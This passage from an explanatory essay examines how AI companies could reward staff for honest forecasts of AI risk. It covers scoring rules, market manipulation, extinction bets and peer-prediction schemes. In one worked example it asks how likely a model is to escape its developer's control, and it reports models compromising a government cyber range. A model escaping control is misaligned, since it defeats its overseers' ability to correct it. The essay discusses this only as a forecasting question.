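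Forecasters who have no evidence can still earn credit by copying. On a site that compares each person's squared error with the average squared error of everyone else, repeating the group's average forecast scores at least as well as leaving a question blank, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. Sempere and Lawsen estimated that someone who only copied the median on Metaculus could reach the top 100 within a few months under the site's points system at the time. People who copy on many questions rarely update, so they also add to the problem of old forecasts.

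Scoring forecasters by their average error encourages them to skip difficult questions. Someone with an average squared error of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. A company can prevent this by assigning the questions, or by scoring each person on the group's forecast until they submit their own.

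### Questions that close early

When a question closes as soon as the event happens, averaging scores over time can also reward forecasters for reporting a much higher probability than they believe. Sempere and Lawsen prove that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule is not proper and can sometimes reward this kind of exaggeration.

Suppose a question is due to run for 100 days, and Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of an incident on day 10 and none after that. If the incident happens, the site averages her score over 10 days, so her early forecasts make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only a tenth, because she can forecast 0% for the remaining 90 days. To minimize her expected error, she should choose her early forecast *p* to minimize

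0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × 0.1p²,

which gives p = 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. A sponsor who didn't notice this might conclude that its researchers had become very pessimistic. It can solve the problem by dividing the total error by 100 days whenever the question closes, since each day's forecast then has the same weight in both cases.

### Outside stakes

An outside stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses from the forecast or the event apart from the forecasting reward. Suppose a higher risk estimate annoys Ana's manager or lowers the value of her shares, so that each unit of reported probability costs her *c*. Moving from 0% to 100% would cost her the whole of *c*, and each percentage point costs a hundredth of it. Under the quadratic score, with *b* now standing for her belief, her expected payment is a constant minus

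K(p − b)² + cp.

This is smallest when

p = b − c/(2K).

With K = $10,000 and a stake of c = $2,000, or only $20 per percentage point, a researcher who believes the risk is 15% does best to report 5%.

Anyone with the same stake who believes the risk is 10% or less does best to report zero, so small risks disappear from the forecasts. The log score handles small risks better. If the sponsor scales it so that lowering a report from 15% to 5% again costs $100, a researcher with the same stake who believes the risk is 15% does best to report about 6.5%, and one who believes it is 1% does best to report about 0.4%.

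Larger payments reduce the distortion but can become very expensive. Suppose an employee owns $500,000 of shares and expects each extra percentage point in her forecast to lower their value by 0.1%, or $500. Then *c* is $50,000, and the company would have to set K at $2.5 million to keep her report within one point of her belief. Most employees have far less influence on the share price than this. But Ana may care just as much about a promotion, and the company can't look up what that promotion is worth to her.

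### Paying people for unwelcome forecasts

The sponsor can instead try to offset the forecaster's stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers experts who care about the decision that follows from their forecast. In its example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in a park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

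Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule in which the sponsor sets its payment so that the payment and the expert's private benefit from the decision together form a proper score. Suppose a company will delay a release if Ana reports a risk of at least 10%, and a delay would cost her a $5,000 bonus. She believes the risk is 15%. With K = $10,000, reporting just under 10% lowers her expected score by only about $25 and lets her keep the bonus. If the company pays her an extra $5,000 whenever her forecast causes a delay, she no longer cares which decision it makes, and the quadratic score gives her a reason to report 15%.

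This works only if the company knows the size of the stake. If a delay really costs Ana $7,000, a $5,000 payment leaves her with a $2,000 incentive to report a risk below 10%. With K at $10,000, she would do so even if she believed the risk was 50%. With K at $1 million, she would do so only if she believed the risk was below about 14.5%. Paying too much causes the opposite problem. If the company pays $7,000 for a delay that costs her $5,000, and K is $1 million, she will report 10% whenever she believes the risk is between about 5.5% and 10%.

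Boutilier proves limits on how far experts will misreport, and how much this can harm the sponsor's decision, when the sponsor knows only roughly the expert's stake in that decision. The limits are tighter if small lies reduce the expert's reward more. The sponsor can save money by penalizing misreports strongly only near the forecasts at which its decision would change. For example, a company that delays releases when the forecast risk reaches 10% needs strong incentives for people who believe the risk is 8% or 12%, but can pay much less to distinguish 60% from 70%.

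Researchers would have a reason to overstate their losses from a delay to raise their compensation. Some stakes, such as loyalty to a team or a wish to see a warning vindicated, are also hard to compensate with money. Compensation is therefore most useful for losses the company already measures, such as the loss of a bonus tied to a launch date.

### Moving the market price

In a market, a researcher with an outside stake can trade to change the price the company sees. Pushing a correct price of 15% down to 5% costs about $700 on average in a logarithmic market with $10,000 stakes. Someone who pushes the price back to 15% expects to earn the same $700, so the manipulator in effect pays others to correct it.

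Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a market in which some traders try to manipulate the price. The average price that manipulators aim for has no effect on the market price, because other traders allow for it. Uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate, since it raises other traders' reward for becoming informed. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), some traders had a reason to push the price in one direction, but the others compensated, and prices stayed about as accurate as without manipulators.

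Real markets seem to correct themselves less completely. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a field experiment on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points, or do nothing. The first two groups started 10 points apart, and without any correction that gap would have lasted until the questions resolved.

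| Time after the trade | Remaining gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 |

More than half of the gap remained after two months. Traders may have taken the new price as evidence that someone had better information. In an earlier experiment with bets on horse races, the economist Colin Camerer found effects that vanished within about 20 minutes. But he canceled his bets before the race, and the bettors probably had firmer views.

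Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. In the half of markets with the most traders, a third of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17% in the other half. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus corrected 47% of the gap, compared with 23% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. For this reason, a company could publish an independent poll beside the market price.

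Manifold's currency could be turned into money only as a donation to charity, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 markets with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover somewhat faster than before, but a gap was still visible after six days. They don't expect higher stakes to solve the problem. A manipulation of the same size costs more in a larger market, but it also costs more to undo, and traders may find an expensive bet more convincing.

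Five percentage points matter a great deal for a rare harm, because a shift of that size can make a 6% risk look like a 1% risk. However, the experiment left out markets that were expensive to move, which removed many prices close to 0% or 100%. In a small internal market, an optimistic price may also go uncorrected if everyone who understands the model's safeguards owns shares in the company, because they may not want to correct it.

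Managers may also stop trusting the price. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers underused market prices when some traders were manipulators. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when no one was manipulating the market. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, another laboratory study, considers making decisions partly random, so that a manipulator can't be sure of getting the desired result. But a company could hardly release a model at random if it believed the model was dangerous.

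### Causing or hiding the incident

Safety researchers can also influence the outcomes they bet on. After Ana moves a market from 5% to 15%, she is $12,100 better off if the incident happens than if it doesn't. She could work less hard on a safeguard or leave a known flaw unfixed. A researcher who bet against an incident could keep quiet about one or classify it as minor.

The ordinary quadratic score rewards prevention as long as reports are below 50%. With K = $10,000, someone who reported 15% earns $7,000 more if there is no incident than if there is one. The market reverses this incentive for Ana because she raised the previous forecast and profits only if an incident happens.

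In 2009 Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo showed that a sponsor can pay forecasters in a way that never gives them a reason to harm it, but only by overpaying. Di, Dimitrov and He note in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (2019) that the cost grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. For example, the sponsor could add a fixed bonus for each forecaster if no incident happens. The bonus doesn't depend on what anyone reports, so it doesn't change the incentive to report honestly. But if researchers may raise the forecast from 5% to as much as 50%, the bonus has to be about $29,400 to ensure that none of them gains from an incident. With twelve researchers, the company would owe about $350,000 in every year without an incident.

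Ordinary pay may be enough to prevent sabotage. Di and colleagues model two employees who decide each week how hard to work on a project and what to forecast about its success. If the company rewards effort well enough compared with the stakes in the market, both employees work hard, as they would without a market, and forecast honestly. If the pay isn't worth the effort to them, they don't work hard with or without a market, but they still forecast honestly. The market can change how they work when effort makes no difference to their pay. The model assumes that the company rewards effort promptly, which is difficult for safety work whose value may take years to appear.

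The sponsor needs large payments to outweigh researchers' shares and career concerns, but small ones to make sure nobody gains by letting an incident happen. Limits on how much each person can trade would reduce the danger, but would also prevent well-informed people from moving the price all the way to what they believe.

Evidence of sabotage is scarce. In 2003 the US government canceled a planned market on events in the Middle East, partly because critics feared that terrorists would profit from attacks. Di and colleagues say that nobody has shown that such fears are justified in practice. The more likely problem at an AI company is a disagreement over whether something counts as a serious incident. The people who decide should therefore have no financial stake in the result, and researchers shouldn't be able to settle a question by choosing whether to report what they find.

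### Warnings that prevent the event

A researcher can lose money by giving a warning that leads to a lower risk. Suppose a market's risk forecast is 5%, and Ana discovers a flaw that makes the true risk 30%. If she raises the forecast to 30% and nothing else changes, she can expect to earn about $3,200. But if the company responds by repairing the flaw and cutting the risk to 2%, she can expect to lose about $2,600, whereas she would have lost nothing by staying silent.

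Ana could recover the loss by lowering the forecast to 2% herself after the repair, but she would have to do so before anyone else heard that the repair worked, and she would gain only about $120 in total. If payment weights had fallen by then, she would recover only part of the loss. The rule that discourages bluffing therefore also penalizes honest researchers when the company acts on their warnings.

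*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that influence the events they predict. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Suppose the risk would be 30% without a warning, and each percentage point in Ana's forecast prompts enough repair work to lower the risk by half a point. A forecast of 20% would then be honest, because it would lower the risk by 10 points, to 20%.

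The quadratic score doesn't reward that forecast most. If Ana reports *p*, the risk becomes 0.3 − 0.5p, and her expected squared error is

0.3 − 1.1p + 2p².

This is smallest at 27.5%, where the actual risk is only about 16%. A bigger warning makes the incident less likely and the outcome easier to predict, which helps her more than the lost accuracy hurts her. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points. They show that for yes-or-no questions, a sponsor can design a score that makes the error as small as it likes, provided the forecast has only limited influence on the event. They also show that this isn't possible for questions with three or more outcomes. Their work also applies to AI systems that make predictions, since developers could train them with the same scores.

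A company could ask what will happen if it releases the model without further repairs, and cancel the question if it makes any. That protects Ana from losing money, but she also earns nothing for the most useful warnings. A better question might be whether outside testers can break the safeguards of the version that existed on March 1. The company can keep a copy of that version for testing and still repair the one it plans to release. For dangers that nobody can safely test, it could pay a separate reward once independent reviewers confirm a flaw was real.

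Most of these strategies exploit a particular feature of the payment scheme, which the sponsor can often change.

| Strategy | What invites it | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing, then correcting the price | Repeated trades by people who hold separate pieces of a puzzle | Separate questions, a fixed order of trades, falling weights |
| Exaggerating or hedging to win | A prize for the top rank | Payment by each person's own score, or a lottery |
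| Withholding or distorting evidence | Competition between colleagues | Group rewards, separate payment for evidence |
| Copying the group | Credit for every forecast, a visible group estimate | Payment only for improvements, a hidden estimate |
| Skipping difficult questions | Average scores on questions people choose | Assigned questions |
| Overstating the risk early on | Averages over only the days a question is open | Division by a fixed number of days |
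| Shading a forecast | Shares, bonuses or career concerns | Larger payments, or compensation for a known stake |
| Moving the price | Few traders, decisions that follow the price | More traders, an independent poll |
| Causing or hiding an incident | Large bets by people who control the outcome | Trading limits, rewards for safety work, independent resolution |
| Staying silent about a flaw that can be repaired | Payment only if the predicted incident happens | Tests of an unrepaired copy, rewards for confirmed flaws |

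## How can a risk be scored if it resolves late or never?

Paying for accuracy is fairly simple when everyone will know within a year whether an incident happened. But many of the most important questions about AI have deadlines in 2050 or 2100, and some are about events that would leave nobody alive to pay or be paid. Both problems distort even honest people's forecasts.

### Waiting ten years for a dollar

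Suppose a company opens a market on whether AI will cause a major disaster within ten years, and all the traders believe the chance is 10%. A contract on "yes" should cost 10 cents and one on "no" 90 cents. But someone who pays 90 cents for "no" and is right receives $1 ten years later, a return of about 1.1% a year. A savings account at 5% would have turned that 90 cents into $1.47.

As a result, the price can stay far too high. Suppose a market pays out in ten years and the traders all know that the risk is 10%. At 5% interest, a dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today, so a 90% chance of that dollar is worth 55 cents. If "yes" trades at 30 cents and "no" at 70, the implied risk is three times too high, but none of the traders will pay 70 cents for something worth 55. They buy "no" only when the price of "yes" rises above 45 cents, and they buy "yes" only when it falls below 6 cents.

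| Years until the market resolves | Prices of "yes" that nobody has a reason to correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% to 14.3% |
| 5 | 7.8% to 29.5% |
| 10 | 6.1% to 44.7% |
| 24 | 3.1% to 72.1% |

These ranges assume that traders pay in full when they buy contracts. Most of each range lies above 10%, so a slow market can make a rare harm look more likely than anyone believes it is. A sponsor could mistake this for pessimism, even when the traders are optimistic.

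Delay does less damage to an ordinary scoring rule. A ten-year wait reduces the value of every possible payment by the same proportion, so honest reporting still pays best. But the $100 that a researcher loses by reporting 5% instead of 15% shrinks to $61 in today's money, and the researcher may have left the company long before the payment is due.

An exchange can shrink the range by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Polymarket has paid 4% a year on a market about whether J. D. Vance will win the 2028 US presidential election, according to *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*. If an exchange paid 4%, compounded, on the purchase price of both contracts, the range in the ten-year market would shrink to between about 9% and 22%. At 5%, the range would disappear. The interest need not cost the exchange much, because it can invest the money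 it holds for traders.

### Bets on extinction

Paying interest doesn't help if the event would kill the traders. A "yes" contract on human extinction pays $1 only when nobody is alive to collect it, so it is worthless even to people who think extinction is likely. "No" pays in every future where anyone can spend the money. In a ten-year market without interest, "no" is a better investment than a savings account whenever it costs less than 61 cents. That holds whether the buyer puts the risk at 0.1% or 90%, because extinction would wipe out the savings too. The implied risk could therefore settle anywhere between 0 and 39%, whatever the traders believe. If the exchange paid full interest, the implied risk would fall to zero.

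Scoring rules fail in the same way. Under the quadratic score, a sponsor can pay only survivors, who receive K(1 − p²), where p is the forecast probability of disaster. This payment is largest when p is zero. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, gives the example of a firm that asks someone how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and pays them only afterwards. The forecaster does best to answer zero, since the firm won't pay if it goes bankrupt. An AI company has the same problem when it asks its staff about disasters that could ruin it, even if those disasters would leave most people unharmed.

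The risk of extinction can also distort markets on smaller catastrophes. Suppose there is a 4% chance that AI kills everyone and a 6% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity. A market on whether AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity should show 10%. But traders care only about futures in which they can collect, so even with full interest the price would be 6/96, or about 6%.

One way around this is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. If Yudkowsky is right, he can at least use the $100 in the meantime.

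The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation, which the borrower repays only if the world survives. Suppose Yudkowsky would ordinarily want 2% a year for postponing his spending. He should accept the bet if he thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is above about 35%. But a bank loan would also go unpaid if everyone died, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate has no reason to take the bet.

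Caplan's side of the bet is even less informative. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, lending it to Yudkowsky would pay better in every future in which Caplan is alive, so he would have profited even if he had thought extinction likely.

In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn. He paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colbourn is therefore borrowing at more than 18% a year after inflation, which is stronger evidence that he expects disaster. Colbourn also took a larger bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027 (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). His opponent guessed that the annual risk of extinction was one in ten million, while Colbourn put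 the chance of doom at about 90% if people build AI with general human abilities.

A sponsor could offer its researchers similar loans, but people also borrow at high rates because they are impatient or short of money. And a borrower who expects the world to end has no reason to keep enough money to repay the loan.

### Predicting another group's forecast

A sponsor can pay for forecasts of extinction right away by scoring them against something other than the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two groups and paying each person based on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to study the question carefully, their best guess about the truth is also their best guess about that median.

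The scheme could also reward laziness. If all the forecasters expect each other to answer zero, each does best by answering zero too. Karger and colleagues argue that this is no longer the best choice if the forecasters know that at least one of them will do the work, and if they all expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

They tested the method in June 2021 with ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes under the quadratic score. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third could win $100 only by lottery.

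| Group | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Quadratic score | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

On this scale, zero is the average error of the group that was not rewarded for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as paying for accuracy against the real outcome, but it did somewhat worse on a second measure that used people's whole range of estimates. Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be nearly right. They might have tried less hard to match a group no better than their own.

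In the second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody could check most of the policy estimates, because the government never carried out those policies. But the forecasts of total deaths did resolve, and they were much too low despite the teams' close agreement on policies. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

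Reciprocal scoring can penalize a researcher for avoiding the shared error. Suppose only Ana knows that the evidence supports a 15% risk, and she expects the other group's median to be 5%. With a quadratic payment and K at $10,000, she loses $100 by reporting 15% instead of 5%. Under the ordinary quadratic score, she would lose the same amount on average by reporting 5% instead of 15%.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to deal with private information. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a company with twelve safety researchers would have six in each group, and the chance that all six miss it is 53%. The company could instead pay its researchers to predict the answers of a panel of outsiders who own no shares in it. It would have to show the outsiders its test results first, because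 otherwise the researchers would have a reason to leave those results out of their forecasts.

### Answers that are surprisingly common

The Bayesian truth serum, introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), needs only one group. Each person answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. The scheme pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and pays extra for accurate predictions of others' answers.

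Suppose a company asks its researchers whether a model's risk exceeds 10%. On average they predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. The main part of the score for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. This is ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, for "yes" and ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13, for "no", so "yes" scores higher even though fewer researchers chose it.

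The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A researcher who believes the model is dangerous will expect more colleagues to agree than a researcher who doesn't, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. This makes honesty the best strategy if the group is large, its members started from the same beliefs, and everyone else is honest. The method can reveal a fear that many researchers have kept to themselves. But if they all underestimate the risk, it rewards them for honestly reporting an estimate that is too low.

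Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried it on a subject that people have reason to lie about. In a study published in 2012, they asked more than 2,000 American psychologists whether they had ever used any of ten questionable research practices. They told one group that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful the answers were, as judged by the formula. In that group, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the others, and 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27%. For most of the other practices, the difference was small or could have been chance. Only 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

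Lehmann argues that this study didn't really test the formula. The psychologists received a link to Prelec's paper and were told that honesty would be rewarded, and being told this may alone explain the results. The survey also asked them how many of their colleagues would refuse to admit to each practice, although the formula rewards honesty only if others are honest.

In other experiments, just telling people that truthful answers earn the most has usually made them more honest. A company can truthfully tell researchers this when an outside event will settle the forecast. Under the truth serum, the claim may be false, and researchers who realize this may distrust the next survey.

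### Stand-ins for the truth

Surrogate scoring replaces the unknown outcome with an imperfect substitute, such as a colleague's report, and corrects the payment for the substitute's errors. Suppose a company wants to know whether a safeguard has a serious flaw, but the question may never be settled. The company asks colleagues to vote. They have an 80% chance of recognizing a real flaw, and they never report one that isn't there.

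Write S₁ for the payment that a forecast would earn if there really were a flaw, and S₀ for what it would earn if there weren't. The company pays S₀ if the colleagues find nothing, and

(S₁ − 0.2 × S₀)/0.8

if they report a flaw. With the quadratic score and K at $10,000, a researcher who reports 15% gets $9,775 if the vote finds nothing and $1,025 if it finds a flaw. If there really is a flaw, she therefore receives 0.8 × $1,025 + 0.2 × $9,775 on average. That is $2,775, exactly what she would have earned if the company had known the truth.

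The correction depends on knowing the error rates. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to estimate them from the participants' reports when nobody knows the truth. But an error that everyone makes is hard to detect from those reports. If the colleagues like the safeguard so much that they recognize only half of its flaws, while the company assumes they recognize 80%, a researcher who believes the risk is 15% gets the best expected score by reporting about 9%. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that used surrogate scoring for forecasts about scientific claims, acknowledges that without knowing the truth it can't claim much about whether the method found the best experts.

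A self-resolving market scores forecasts against its own last forecast instead of the actual outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a design in which people forecast one after another, and the market has a small chance of closing after each forecast. Everyone except the last few earns money for moving the forecast toward the final one. The last few receive a flat fee because they could influence the final forecast too easily.

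Suppose Ana moves the risk from 5% to 15%, with b at $10,000. If later forecasters have evidence of their own and the market closes at 30%, she earns about $2,500. If they share the earlier forecasters' optimism and move the forecast back to 5%, she loses about $510, even if an incident later proves her right. If the true risk was 15%, an ordinary market would have paid her $700 on average.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if people start from the same beliefs, their evidence is independent given the truth, and enough informed forecasters come later. But researchers who share an employer and a set of test results don't have independent evidence. Under this design, nobody earns anything if everyone simply repeats the first forecast.

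The experiments so far are not encouraging. In two that Lehmann reviews, self-resolving markets were about as accurate as ordinary ones or slightly worse. But in the first, few participants passed a test on the rules, and in the second, the 78 participants' forecasts on yes-or-no questions were no better than chance. In another experiment, people whose pay depended on matching one another soon learned to coordinate on false answers, and they were less truthful than people paid a flat fee.

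Payments based on other people's forecasts may still encourage researchers to update their own. In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020), 891 online workers forecast 18 events over a week. Those who were paid daily for agreeing with others more than chance would produce returned and changed their forecasts more often than those who were paid after the outcomes were known. But their forecasts were not more accurate, and a week is short for a study of long-term forecasting.

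A mild shared bias may be less of a problem. In *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm*, Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues (2023) simulated experts who decide by majority vote whether each prediction came true and often reject results they dislike. As long as this bias stayed below a threshold, the experts gradually came to believe the truth. This worked only because the simulation kept producing real outcomes, which nobody will have for extinction.

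### Payment by judges

A sponsor can also let judges decide which arguments deserve money. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for changing its estimates. One estimate was a 15% chance that, if someone developed artificial general intelligence by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and as a result go extinct or lose most of its potential. The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

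Beckstead, who announced the prizes for the fund, said the estimates were his own betting odds. People might reasonably doubt that a fund that had already spent tens of millions of dollars on such risks would admit they were small. A separate panel of superforecasters was therefore to review some entries and could recommend awards of $200,000 or more for entrants the fund had wrongly passed over. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for the best statement and the best criticism of its position, so someone who agreed with the 15% figure could still win a prize.

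Within months, judges can reward forecasters for their reasoning as well as their probabilities. But entrants win by persuading the judges, so they gain by appealing to what the judges already believe. If all the judges are optimistic, a weak argument for a 7% risk may beat a strong argument for a 35% risk.

The thresholds also favored arguments for lower risk. If an estimate moves gradually and without bias from 15% until it reaches either 7% or 35%, it has a 71% chance of reaching 7% first, because 7% is closer. With thresholds of 7% and 23%, the chances would have been equal.

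The fund never properly tested its prizes because FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was open. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would be paid. A company that promises its researchers money in ten years should put it in a separate account at the start.

### Questions that resolve sooner

A company can pay for forecasts of earlier events that bear on a distant risk instead of scoring the risk directly. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend choosing events that are closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to one another. For example, forecasts of five benchmarks that all rise whenever models improve would give the company little more information about the risk than a forecast of one.

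A company can measure how informative a short-term question is about a long-term risk by asking researchers how each answer would change their forecast. Suppose Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will escape its developer's control in the next year. She would raise her estimate to 15% if one did and lower it to 2.5% if none did. Another question, about a benchmark score, has a 50% chance of resolving yes, and the answer would move her estimate only to 6% or 4%. The average squared change in her estimate is 0.0025 for the escape question and 0.0001 for the benchmark question, so the escape question is 25 times as informative by this measure.

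Choice-matching, another method that Lehmann reviews, uses such links to reward answers to the distant question too. It pays people partly for how well others who gave the same long-run answer predict the short-run event. A researcher who says the long-run risk is low therefore earns more if others who say so forecast well. This works only if people with different long-run views also expect different things in the short run. In one survey that used the method to ask Warsaw residents about solar panels and reforestation, only 54% believed in the link that the researchers had assumed between the two questions.

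Tests of AI models can provide questions that resolve within months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has models try to break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. If a company had asked in April whether a model would compromise the hardest network by the end of the year, a researcher who said 20% would have a squared error of 0.64, and one who said 70% would have an error of 0.09.

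The result also shows that such questions need careful wording. The models worked without human help, but the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A question that required the intended access might still be open. A sensible next question is whether a model can do the same against active defenders.

A good forecast of this test is little help in estimating the chance of a disaster. The researcher who said 70% understood how fast models were improving at hacking, but whether an attack shuts down a country's power supply also depends on who gets the model, what they want, and how quickly others repair the damage. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

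## Could staff at AI companies be paid this way?

Employees of AI companies often learn how capable a new model is, and when it will come out, well before the public does. If they use this knowledge to bet in a public prediction market, they can lose their jobs and may face prosecution. An employer can probably buy the same information through an internal forecasting scheme, but most companies that have tried internal markets have given them up.

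### Bets on public markets

In February 2026 OpenAI fired an employee after investigating the use of confidential information to trade on prediction markets. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), OpenAI didn't disclose the employee's name or the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the trades concerned safety. The financial analytics firm Unusual Whales had identified 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events across 60 Polymarket accounts. Thirteen new accounts placed over $309,000 in trades in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. These patterns suggest insider trading but don't prove it.

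In the next case, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on May 27. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he took data from an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" and used it to bet on Polymarket under the alias AlphaRaccoon. Between October 15 and December 4, 2025, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. The commodities charge carries up to 10 years in prison, and each of the others up to 20.

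The bets concerned Google's annual list of popular searches. *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*, a guide for employers by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains the legal basis. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, filed a parallel civil complaint under Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the agency's Rule 180.1. The agency treats the contracts as "swaps" because their value depends on events with economic consequences.

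Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court on September 2 to dismiss the charges. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, that US law doesn't cover a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). On whether US law applies, prosecutors allege that the team that chooses which contracts the platform lists works mainly in New York (Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

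Rulings in related cases leave the law unsettled. On October 26, a judge in the same district refused to dismiss charges against a soldier accused of betting on classified plans to capture Venezuela's president. The judge held that the Act covers people who trade on misappropriated information, but left for trial the question of whether the contracts were swaps (Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). About two weeks later, another judge in the district found that a platform's sports contracts were not swaps because they didn't depend on events with a potential economic consequence (The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid*, 2026).

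That second ruling probably wouldn't protect a safety researcher, because an AI model causing a billion dollars of damage has a much clearer economic consequence than the result of a football game. Wire fraud charges also don't depend on whether the contract is a swap.

Employers can fire people without waiting for the courts. OpenAI updated its policy to ban bets based on confidential information shortly before it dismissed the employee, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor contacted more than 100 firms in March and found that few had explicit rules. By May a few more did, including the data storage company Seagate, which now bans "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject", according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026). Polymarket has prohibited trades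 on stolen confidential information since March.

Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to ban trades on any subject connected to the employer or the employee's role. Under such a rule, a safety researcher at an AI company could hardly bet on AI risk, even without inside information.

### Bets that the employer authorizes

Insider trading of this kind is wrong because the trader uses information against its owner's wishes. In an internal market, the owner asks employees to use it. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, also points out that insiders drive other traders away from a public market, but in a company market everyone is an insider and knows it. If the employer funds the market, employees win money from the employer, which gets the information it paid for.

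Gambling law could still be a problem if employees risk their own money. A company can avoid most of this legal risk by giving them the money to trade with, or by paying each person according to a proper scoring rule that never produces a negative payment. The payment then looks much like a bonus.

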